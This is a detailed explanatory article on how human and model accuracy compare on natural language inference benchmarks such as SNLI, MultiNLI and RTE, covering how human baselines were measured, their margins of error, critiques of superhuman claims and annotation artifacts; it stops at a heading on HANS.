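# Human and model accuracy on natural language inference benchmarks: why models have scored lower, and what the gap measures

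## The inference task and what it means to compare people with models

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or computer model reads a short text, the premise, assumes it is true, and decides whether a second short text, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have used this task to test how well machines understand what they read. Earlier researchers called it recognizing textual entailment.

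The premise can be a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field." In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed this caption to the people who wrote their test items, with one sample hypothesis for each of the three labels.

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Definitely correct, given the premise |
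| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | Possibly correct; the caption mentions neither a stick nor the dogs' age |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | Definitely incorrect; the dogs cannot run and sit at once |

### Why inference stood in for understanding

The theoretical case for the inference task goes back to the logician Richard Montague, who called entailment "the basic aim of semantics". Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) quote the phrase in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* to explain why the task is considered important. In formal semantics, knowing what a sentence means is knowing the conditions under which it is true, and anyone who knows those conditions can work out what else must be true when they are met.

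There were also practical reasons to use NLI. Translation and question answering require understanding too, but a system can fail at them for other reasons, such as trouble producing well-formed output. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that NLI avoids those difficulties. The output is one of three labels, so nearly all of the difficulty is in understanding the two sentences, with their quantifiers, tenses, pronouns, beliefs and ambiguities. Almost anyone can label items without training in linguistics, which makes large collections affordable.

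*Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), which describes one of the stronger models of its day, repeats Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning's earlier claim that mastering open-ended inference is necessary, "if not sufficient", for true understanding. Taken literally, this makes failure more informative than success, because a model could score well without truly understanding language.

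### What counts as following

Natural language inference (NLI) can be deductive or defeasible. In a deductive proof, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and nothing learnt later can overturn it. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with defeasible inference, which yields only probable conclusions. For example, someone who knows that parrots and eagles fly may infer that birds fly, then have to take it back on learning about ostriches.

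The working definition comes from the first public contest on the task, which PASCAL, a European research network, held in 2005. The organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, say in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, using ordinary knowledge of language and the world. Very probable inferences count. In one item, the text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers marked this true, although he could have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994. *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), from NIST, the US standards agency that took over the contests, gives the later standard wording, which is that a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader of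 the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, found counterexamples to each logical definition of entailment they considered. "There are Algerians in Paris" should entail that there are Algerians in France, but it does not strictly imply it, because Paris could have belonged to another country. Any reader told that most passengers survived a crash would conclude that some died, although the report would still be true if everyone had lived. Strict implication also counts too much as entailment. A self-contradictory text strictly implies every sentence, and a few simple axioms strictly imply theorems that took great mathematicians years to prove.

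Under this definition, typical readers determine the right answer, so they cannot be wrong as a group, and one person's accuracy measures how often that person agrees with the others. Korman et al. prefer a definition that asks whether the typical reader would be *justified* in drawing the inference, so the majority can be mistaken. The large benchmarks nevertheless continued to decide labels by counting votes.

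### Both texts describe the same event

The sentence about pets on the couch contradicts the caption only if both describe the same dogs at the same moment. Otherwise both sentences could be true, and the label would be neutral.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. Without the assumption that both sentences describe the same event, contradictions arise only between sweeping universal claims. With it, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court counts as contradicting one about having a sandwich for lunch. They adopted the assumption and used photo captions to make it natural, since writers and labellers could suppose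 that both sentences described one picture. Most later datasets kept the assumption.

Models trained on such data learn the convention and then apply it where it does not hold. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) begins with a pair that all five annotators had marked as a contradiction. One sentence is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and the other describes a man driving down a lonely road. Without the assumption that there is only one road, the natural label is neutral. The researchers then paired factual claims with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia, often about something else entirely, and labelled 1,143 pairs by hand, 905 of them as neutral. A model trained only on photo-caption pairs recognised 22% of the neutral ones. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose Google model that was given eight solved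 examples first, recognised 90%, but only 37% of the contradictions it reported were real. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the researchers sampled only pairs on which another NLI model had already predicted entailment or contradiction. They do show that a model can read both sentences correctly and still give the wrong label because it misapplies the convention.

### Gold labels, accuracy and the human baseline

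Scoring a test requires a single reference answer for each item, called the gold label. For the two largest English datasets, four crowd workers (people paid through an online platform, usually without special training) labelled each test pair. Their labels and the one the item's writer intended make five votes, and any label with at least three becomes gold. The standard scores leave out the roughly 2% of pairs with no such majority. Some gold labels have only three votes, and *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) cites evidence that noise and careless workers don't fully explain such splits.

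Accuracy is the share of items on which an answer matches the gold label. The baseline is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is about 33% with three balanced labels and 50% with two. Labels in real datasets are slightly unbalanced, and Williams and colleagues report an accuracy of 34% to 37% from always giving the most common label. Because the baseline depends on the number of labels, an accuracy of 60% is one fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on a two-label test and two fifths of the way on a three-label test.

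The human baseline is the score people get when they take the test. Benchmarks measure it differently, and the result depends on who the people are, what instructions they had and which items the test's makers kept. In 2005, three outside teams labelled portions of the PASCAL data and matched the gold labels on 91% to 96% of items. The organisers had already removed about a third of the original pairs, either because two judges disagreed or because an item looked controversial, so the teams were labelling items that people were more likely to agree about.

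A baseline can also rest on very few people. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports a Hebrew test on which two annotators answered the same 315 items and scored 82.9% and 89.1%. The better of two prompted models scored 79.9%. The gap is therefore about three points or nine, depending on which annotator is used as the baseline, and a score near 80% on 315 items has a margin of error of about four points either way. The test's gold labels follow from how the researchers built each item rather than from a vote. For instance, an article counts as entailing its human-written summary.

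### The datasets and the kinds of test

The 2005 contest supplied 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, with two labels. The sixteen competing groups mostly scored between 50% and 60%, barely above chance. Later datasets were also small. SICK, released in 2014, had 4,500 training examples, partly machine-made, which was too few for the neural networks then coming into use. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) of 2015 was much larger, with 570,152 pairs made by having about 2,500 crowd workers write hypotheses for photo captions. But captions seldom involve time, belief or possibility, and within two years the best models were a few points short of human accuracy. In response, Williams and colleagues built MultiNLI, which they first circulated in 2017 and published in 2018. Its 433,000 pairs draw on ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, government reports,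 fiction and travel guides. Five of the ten appear only in the development and test portions, to measure how well models handle unfamiliar kinds of text.

In standard sets such as SNLI and MultiNLI, writers produced the test items by the same process as the training items, so a score is an average over whatever they happened to write. A diagnostic set covers less, but its makers write or tag items to isolate particular phenomena, such as negation or word order, so that a low score points to a specific weakness. HANS is a diagnostic set that generates its items from sentence templates.

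An adversarial set consists of items that a particular model got wrong. For Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool a model, and the builders kept those that succeeded after other people confirmed the label. Because the items were selected for the target model's errors, its first score on them doesn't estimate how often it errs on ordinary text. Usage of the term varies, and *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) also classes HANS as adversarial, although no model was used to choose its items.

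### Fine-tuning and prompting

Researchers test models on these sets in two ways, which can give very different scores. The first, fine-tuning, updates a model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of the task, often the several hundred thousand in SNLI or MultiNLI. The model learns the annotators' habits along with the task, including the same-event convention and where they draw the line between "might be" and "definitely".

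Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples to the model's input before the new item, without changing the model's weights. Zero-shot prompting includes no examples. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used a typical zero-shot prompt, which contains the premise, the hypothesis and an instruction to answer in one word whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The prompt does not mention that both texts describe the same event, or how probable an inference has to be to count. The crowd workers who labelled SNLI and MultiNLI had written instructions, worked examples and a page of frequently asked questions, so a few-shot prompt is closer to the conditions in which they worked.

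The examples have helped more in some studies than in others. Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, which are language models trained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions. On four of five benchmarks, the models did poorly with no examples, but a single example raised accuracy sharply, and the gains levelled off at around ten. In 2026 tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, however, the base model OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on a sample of MultiNLI with no examples and 89.0% with five. Newer models probably explain some of the difference. Scoring may also contribute, since the later study corrected for a model's standing preference for one answer word, while the earlier one took the most probable choice.

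Neither fine-tuning nor prompting scores higher on every benchmark. In the same 2026 tests, RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, reached 87.8% on MultiNLI after fine-tuning, ahead of the far larger GPT-4o (81.5%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (74.2%) under zero-shot prompting. On RTE, a two-label set from the early contests with far less training data, RoBERTa scored 70.8%, behind GPT-4o at 80.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 88.5%. This is probably because fine-tuning on MultiNLI's huge training set teaches a model how the annotators label, while a prompted model has to infer this without those examples. The prompted models also answered without step-by-step reasoning and from a single prompt template, so their scores are not an upper limit on their accuracy.

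Models have passed the human score on the standard tests. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned models generally match people on unseen items of the kind they trained on, but remain well behind them on inference across specialised fields. Its evidence on prompted models, however, comes from long-superseded systems. Researchers continued to report gaps on diagnostic and adversarial sets, on specialist texts such as scientific papers, in languages other than English, and on items where people disagree.

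## MultiNLI in GLUE: how a human score was measured and then passed

Claims that models match people on MultiNLI are based on one pair of human scores, 92.0% and 92.8%, which two researchers at New York University collected in 2019. MultiNLI was by then part of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of nine English tests with a public leaderboard and a single average score. Four of the nine are inference tests, including RTE, which merges pairs from four of the early entailment contests.

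In the year after GLUE's launch, the best average score rose from 70.0 to 83.9. It was unclear how much room for improvement remained, because human scores existed for only some of the tests and came from very different procedures. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) therefore measured human performance on all nine tests using the same procedure.

### How the workers took the test

Nangia and Bowman hired crowd workers through Hybrid, a platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For each test, a worker read a page of instructions that described the job, explained the labels and gave at least one example. A page of frequently asked questions added details, such as whether the labels were balanced. The worker then labelled 20 practice items drawn at random from the development data, five to a page. A "Show" button revealed the correct labels and marked the worker's mistakes in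 red.

Workers who got less than 65% of the practice items right could not continue. This was a weak filter, because the platform let people change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Nangia and Bowman set the threshold low because they meant it only to encourage a reasonable effort. Practice paid $7.60 an hour on average, and the main task paid $17.

For the main task, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random items from each test set, except WNLI, the smallest, where they used 145 of the 147 items. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority label counted as the human answer. MultiNLI has three labels, so five votes can split two, two and one. This happened on about 2% of its items, and Nangia and Bowman then used whichever tied label was more common in the development data. GLUE's organisers keep the test labels private, so they scored the workers' answers themselves.

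### What people and models scored

MultiNLI's matched test set uses the kinds of English found in the training data, and its mismatched set uses kinds that the training data lacks. The models in the comparison were BERT, which Google had released the year before, and MT-DNN, a version of BERT that Microsoft researchers had trained on several tasks at once.

| Accuracy (%) | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched | RTE |
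|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority of five | 92.0 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| BERT | 86.7 | 85.9 | 70.1 |
| MT-DNN | 87.9 | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| People, only items where all five agreed | 98.5 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| BERT, the same items | 96.4 | 90.8 | 73.0 |

People found MultiNLI and RTE about equally easy, but BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE than on MultiNLI. Nangia and Bowman attribute this to training data, because MultiNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE has only 2,500. MT-DNN's results fit that explanation. Its joint training let it apply what it had learned from MultiNLI to RTE, where it scored 8.5 points below people, while BERT scored 23.5 points below them.

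The lower rows of the table come from a check on why people missed items. Restricting the test to unanimous items removes pairs that the instructions failed to settle and pairs that people find truly uncertain. BERT had learned the labelling habits from the training data, without the instructions, so its score should rise only because the uncertain pairs are gone.

On GLUE's test of whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, scoring only the unanimous items raised people's accuracy by 9.0 points and BERT's by 3.2. Nangia and Bowman concluded that imprecise instructions had lowered people's scores on this test. On MultiNLI, by contrast, people gained about 6.5 points on both test sets, while BERT gained 9.7 on matched items and 4.9 on mismatched ones. Since BERT gained about as much as people did, the contested pairs were probably hard in themselves, and clearer instructions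 would have recovered only part of the missing 8%.

Even when all five workers chose the same label, it differed from the gold label on 1.5% of the matched pairs and 0.8% of the mismatched ones. If entailment is whatever typical readers would infer, five readers who all agree are unlikely to be wrong, so some of these gold labels are probably mistakes.

### Twenty examples against 393,000

Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative, meaning that people could probably do better. The workers were not experts, and they had short instructions and 20 practice items. On GLUE's test of grammatical acceptability, they scored 66.4 on the test's correlation measure, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. However, the estimate combines the votes of five people, which usually gives a better result than one person alone, so it is conservative for a group of five but not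 necessarily for an individual.

People and models were also doing slightly different tasks, because a worker had 20 examples from which to learn the annotators' habits, while BERT had 393,000.

The Quora test shows how much this can matter. BERT beat people on it by 8.9 points, but Nangia and Bowman could not write concise instructions that matched the supplied labels, because they had no access to the material used to create the dataset and could not infer simple rules from the data. BERT could learn whatever regularities there were from 364,000 training examples. Its lead shows that it had learned the dataset's patterns better than the workers had, not that it understood questions better.

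To put BERT in something closer to the workers' position, the researchers fine-tuned it again on much less data.

| Training examples for BERT | MultiNLI matched (%) | MultiNLI mismatched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 393,000 | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| 5,000 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| 1,000 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| 500 | 61.8 | 63.0 |

When trained on 500 examples, 25 times as many as the workers saw, BERT scored only about halfway between random guessing and the human score. With 5,000 examples, it was still about 16 points behind. On the Quora test, its lead over people disappeared when it was trained on 1,000 examples or fewer.

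The comparison is still uneven, because BERT had to infer the meaning of the three labels from the examples, without written instructions. But it shows that in 2019 the small gap on MultiNLI depended on a very large training set.

Newer models no longer need solved examples, and OLMo 3 32B scored about 91% without any. MultiNLI has been public for years, so its items may be in a model's pretraining data. Madaan and colleagues tested whether this matters by pretraining two models and comparing their scores on all items with their scores on items that shared no long word sequences with the training text. Many MultiNLI items did overlap, probably because the premises come from public sources, but the overlap raised scores by almost nothing. They did not test OLMo, but their result makes memorised answers a less likely explanation for its score.

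### The margin of error on the human score

The human score is an estimate from a sample of 500 items, and a different sample would have given a slightly different figure. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.92$ and $n = 500$ this is about 0.012, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, on either side. A human score of 92% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 89.6% to 94.4%, and a model score of 93% does not show that the model is more accurate than people.

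The margins for the separate MultiNLI scores are wider still. Nangia and Bowman do not say how they divided the 500 items between the matched and mismatched sets. If they split them evenly, each set would have 250 items and a margin of about 3.4 points. The human score was 0.8 points higher on the mismatched set, which is too small a difference to show by itself that people find those items easier.

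Models are scored on the whole test set, which has 19,643 pairs according to *MosaicBERT* (2023). At 92% accuracy, the margin of error on a model's score is only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the human score. Reducing the human margin to half a point would take about 11,300 pairs, or more than 56,000 judgements at five labels each.

These figures account only for chance in which items were sampled. A new group of workers, or the same group with different instructions, could also change the score. Model scores vary too. When Nangia and Bowman repeated BERT's fine-tuning on the same RTE data, it scored 69.2% instead of 70.1%.

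### When models passed the human score

Models passed the human estimate for the GLUE average first. Nangia and Bowman described the leaderboard as of 24 May 2019. By 25 June, Microsoft (2019) had announced that MT-DNN had reached their human estimate of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder successor to the suite, reports that the best average in early July was 88.4.

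The higher overall average did not mean that models had caught up on inference, because GLUE weights its nine tests equally and models were far ahead on the Quora test, where people had struggled with the labels. In May, MT-DNN's lead on that test alone added 1.2 points to its overall average relative to people's, almost as much as the best model's total lead of 1.3 points in July. On RTE, the best model scored 86.3%, more than seven points below people, and Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gap to be difficult to close.

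Most of it closed within months. The table gives the scores of the main systems on the official test sets.

| System | Date | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority of five | May 2019 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| T5 | Paper first posted October 2019 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | On the leaderboard by January 2022 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| T-NLRv5 | On the leaderboard by January 2022 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 |

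T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, was the first of these models to score slightly higher than people on the matched set. The scores in the table come from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). An undated web page, *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, lists T5 at 92.0% and 91.7%, probably from an earlier submission. If so, T5's first result on the matched set equaled the human score.

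Microsoft's T-NLRv5 has the best claim to being the first model to outscore people on MultiNLI as a whole and on RTE. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation*, reproduce the top of the leaderboard as of 1 January 2022, where T-NLRv5 is the only system that beats people on RTE. Bajaj, Xiong and colleagues (2022) described the model as METRO-LM in the technical paper, *METRO*, in April 2022. They called it the first to surpass the human estimate on both tests, the last in GLUE where people had still been ahead.

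The claim that the model passed people on MultiNLI depends on averaging the matched and mismatched results. The model scored 0.6 points above people on matched items and 0.4 points below them on mismatched ones. Microsoft's announcement, *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining*, reports averages of 92.5 for the model and 92.4 for people. One more correct answer among the 500 human-labelled items would have raised the human average by about 0.2 points, putting it above the model's. By January 2022, none of the listed systems had reached the human score of 92.8% on the mismatched set.

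The lead of half a point on RTE is also well within the margin of error. A later model, Vega v2, reached 96.0% on the test of 3,000 items, 2.4 points above people. The margin of error on that difference, counting the sampling error of both scores, is about 2.3 points, so the lead is just large enough that the choice of items alone is unlikely to explain it.

By then, systems were trained on far more than RTE's own 2,500 examples. Bajaj and colleagues first trained their model on MultiNLI, SNLI and Adversarial NLI together, then continued training it on RTE. They also penalised the model for changing its answer when its input changed very slightly. The gap between BERT and people on RTE closed mainly because researchers used labels from other datasets and pretrained larger and better models.

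Scores on MultiNLI were levelling off at the same time. After ordinary fine-tuning, Bajaj and colleagues' models scored 90.3% on the matched development set with 184 million parameters, 91.7% with 434 million, 92.2% with 1.6 billion and 92.3% with 5.4 billion, so the last increase more than tripled the model's size but added only 0.1 percentage points.

The likely reason is that few of the remaining errors were clear ones. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, had got "wrong", and found some ambiguity in every one. In one, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis says that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The gold label is neutral, presumably because there could have been a third campaign. The model chose entailment, as do most people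 when researchers ask a larger group.

Developers have since largely stopped reporting MultiNLI scores. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that only one release paper for a large language model, GPT-3's, included any inference benchmark, and it used Adversarial NLI. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) also describes a shift to general reasoning tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. As a result, the strongest current models have no official leaderboard score.

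The lower scores of prompted models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2026 tests are not useful evidence of a renewed gap between models and humans, because those models lacked the crowd workers' instructions and practice. Fine-tuned models had matched a vote of five crowd workers by the start of 2022, but the test cannot show whether any model has done better than that.

### Objections to the human baseline

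The most thorough critique of such comparisons is *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), a position paper on natural language understanding (NLU). It examines SuperGLUE, which reuses RTE and its human score, and SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. It concludes that claims of superhuman performance were not adequately grounded. Several of its objections apply to RTE and, by extension, to MultiNLI.

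They say the most glaring problem is that people and models are scored on different sets of items. On RTE, people labelled 500 of 3,000 items, and on one of SuperGLUE's question-answering tests only 100 of 3,245. This seems less serious for RTE, because Nangia and Bowman chose their 500 items at random. The subset therefore differs in difficulty from the full test only by chance, which the margin of error already allows for. The objection would be stronger if someone had selected the items for clarity, as the organisers of the 2005 contest did.

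Another complaint is that benchmarks use different rules to combine several people's answers into one score. Most SuperGLUE tasks take a majority vote, but one on word meanings averages the scores of individual annotators. The first version of SQuAD scores one person's answer against the answers of others, which probably underestimates human performance. A model that "beats humans" by two points on two of these tests may have beaten a majority vote on one and an average individual on the other. But MultiNLI and RTE use the same rule, so their human scores are comparable.

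Pay also varied widely, from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 on others, and is unknown for one task. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may explain some suspiciously low human scores, but they have no experiment that varied only pay. The workers who labelled MultiNLI and RTE earned $17 an hour, towards the upper end of the range.

The objection to the gold labels is harder to assess. Declerck and colleagues list RTE items that they consider wrong or misleading, and some of their examples are convincing. In one, the premise "In most Pacific countries there are very few women in parliament" is labelled as entailing that women are poorly represented in parliament, although the hypothesis doesn't mention the Pacific. In another, the premise is that an official visit marks a further step in normalising relations between Britain and Argentina, but it is labelled as not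 entailing that those relations are growing more cooperative.

Other examples are more doubtful. In one, the premise is that Compuware *claims* former employees revealed its trade secrets, and the hypothesis is that trade secrets were stolen. The gold label is "not entailment", which looks right, since a company's accusation does not establish a theft. Even researchers looking for errors can be challenged on what counts as one, which suggests that these labels are uncertain.

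Their list also gives no error rate. The closest figure comes from Nangia and Bowman, who found that when all five workers agreed on an RTE item, their answer contradicted the gold label 2.6% of the time. If most of those labels are wrong, they lower the human score by roughly as much as Vega v2's entire lead.

Mistaken labels lower models' scores too, so they bias the comparison only if models can learn to reproduce them. Declerck and colleagues argue that this happens because models, unlike people, can pick up accidental patterns shared by the training and test items. Their evidence is that systems scored lower on the unanimous items than on the full set in some GLUE tests. On MultiNLI and RTE, however, BERT scored higher on the unanimous items, so the argument remains plausible for these two tests but this evidence does not support it.

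Declerck and colleagues write that without new measurements under fair conditions, one cannot claim that people are still better than the systems either. They recommend better training and pay for annotators, occasional new test items, and publication of each annotator's answers so that others can recompute the human score under a different rule.

### How much evaluators report about the people they test

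Reporting standards have begun to turn such advice into specific requirements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, requires evaluators who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also report statistics on human performance, the testing conditions, the resources allowed, and any differences between the human and model tests. Evaluators with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

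Nangia and Bowman's study predates the standard by six years but would meet much of it. They describe recruitment, practice, instructions, pay and the voting rule, and they score people with the same measures as models. They do not report how many workers took part, what their backgrounds were, whether they had a time limit, or whether they could look things up. Readers cannot tell whether a few prolific workers supplied most of the labels, in which case the human score would depend heavily on those individuals.

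Recent evaluations often report less. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. The comparison covers all the STREAM criteria, not just those on human baselines.

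*HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed human baselines in a neighbouring field, covering the papers behind 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 of the papers included a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. One of the 49 stated how long people had to answer.

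## SNLI and HANS: high scores from surface cues

Some of the accuracy that brought models level with people came from patterns with little to do with inference. In 2018, two research groups separately trained models to label SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses without showing them the premises. A label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Both groups' models labeled about two thirds of the SNLI items correctly.

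### The habits of crowd workers

For each photo caption, SNLI's crowd workers had to write one hypothesis per label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) suggests that workers settled on a few quick ways to do this. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is a vaguer version of the caption, that there are at least three people on a loading dock. The neutral one adds a motive, that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction uses "not" to deny that she is taking money for any of them.

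These habits left annotation artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label without inference. In SNLI, general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" suggest entailment. Adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives and stated reasons suggest a neutral label. The words "nobody" and "no" suggest contradiction, as do activities that rule out most others, such as sleeping. Contradictions also mention cats unusually often, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

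The instructions may have encouraged some of this. For a caption about two dogs in a field, the sample entailed hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral hypothesis added a purpose, "to catch a stick".

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed SNLI pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

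Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word $w$ gives away a label $l$ by the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

All 52 hypotheses they counted with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". But such words are rare, and none of the five that Gururangan and colleagues found most indicative of contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) mistakenly write that 90% of SNLI's contradictions contain a form of "sleep", when about 90% of the hypotheses containing such a word are contradictions.

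### Labelling without the premise

A hypothesis-only model combines many weak clues of this kind. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based only on which words and pairs of adjacent words occur in the hypothesis, while Poliak and colleagues used a neural network that processes the words in order.

| Accuracy without the premise (%) | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
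| Always giving the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Poliak and colleagues | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

On SNLI, this accuracy is about halfway between chance and a perfect score. MultiNLI's more varied texts seem to have weakened the clues without removing them.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six their model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. On Adversarial NLI, hypothesis-only models still score around 50%.

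A model can also succeed without the premise by using real knowledge about the world rather than an artifact. One of the ten datasets asks whether a participant in an event was, for example, aware or sentient. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that saw both sentences. It had learned, among other things, that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which made the premise unnecessary.

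These results also show only that a model *could* use the clues, not how much a model that sees both sentences relies on them. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested this by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa on complete MultiNLI pairs and then removing the premises at test time. Both models' accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than always giving the most common label. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were not exploiting artifacts. But a model that was never trained on empty premises may give the same label whenever the premise is missing and still use the clues when it is present.

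### Accuracy on the hard items

Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "Easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "Hard" items, which it had got wrong. They then tested three of the best models of the time, which had trained on complete pairs.

| SNLI accuracy (%) | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
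| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

All three models scored more than 20 points lower on the Hard items than on the Easy ones. On MultiNLI's matched set, DIIN fell from 87.6% on Easy items to 64.1% on Hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that researchers had overestimated the models' ability.

The models must also have used the premise. A model that relied only on the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero on the Hard items, because those clues point to the wrong label there. Mistaken and debatable labels may also explain some of the drop, since the Hard set probably contains more than its share of them. If an annotator chose the wrong label, the wording of the hypothesis will often point to a different one. Gururangan and colleagues report no human score on the Hard set, so their results don't show how much of the 20-point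 drop would also occur in people's scores.

Dataset builders also can't just delete the Easy items, because the problem is the imbalance across the whole set, not any single item. If they removed the contradictions containing "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a new clue. They would also lose useful examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal.

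### Sentences without nouns

Talman and colleagues deleted every word of a given class from both the premise and the hypothesis in MultiNLI pairs. With the nouns deleted, one premise reads "To be sure, not all are" and its hypothesis reads "Every single is a". BERT still correctly labelled the pair as a contradiction. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the matched development set, where it scored 83.7% with intact text.

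| Words removed | From training text only (%) | From test text only (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 82.4 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Adverbs | 80.2 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Verbs | 81.4 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Nouns | 80.7 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| All except nouns and verbs | 71.1 | 52.9 | 61.3 |

Deleting the nouns from the test items lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by 14 points. Talman and colleagues argue that nobody can reason from the meaning of such sentences, so BERT must be using other clues. The same deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the first part of Adversarial NLI by 30 points, and they take this larger drop as evidence that Adversarial NLI has fewer artifacts.

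The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study did not test people on the damaged text. A person could probably label the example above too, since "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. Deleting adverbs lowered accuracy nearly as much as deleting nouns, although MultiNLI has far fewer adverbs. One likely reason is that "not" and "never" usually count as adverbs. Negation is both an artifact and part of what a sentence means, so the loss of either could explain the drop.

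The scores in the first column are even weaker evidence about artifacts. For those scores, BERT was trained on damaged text but tested on intact text, and removing nouns from the training text lowered its score by only about three points. BERT had already learned a great deal about English in pretraining, so the damaged examples may have been enough to teach it what the three labels mean. The experiment does establish that a model can score high on MultiNLI without understanding every part of a sentence.

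### The three shortcuts that HANS tests

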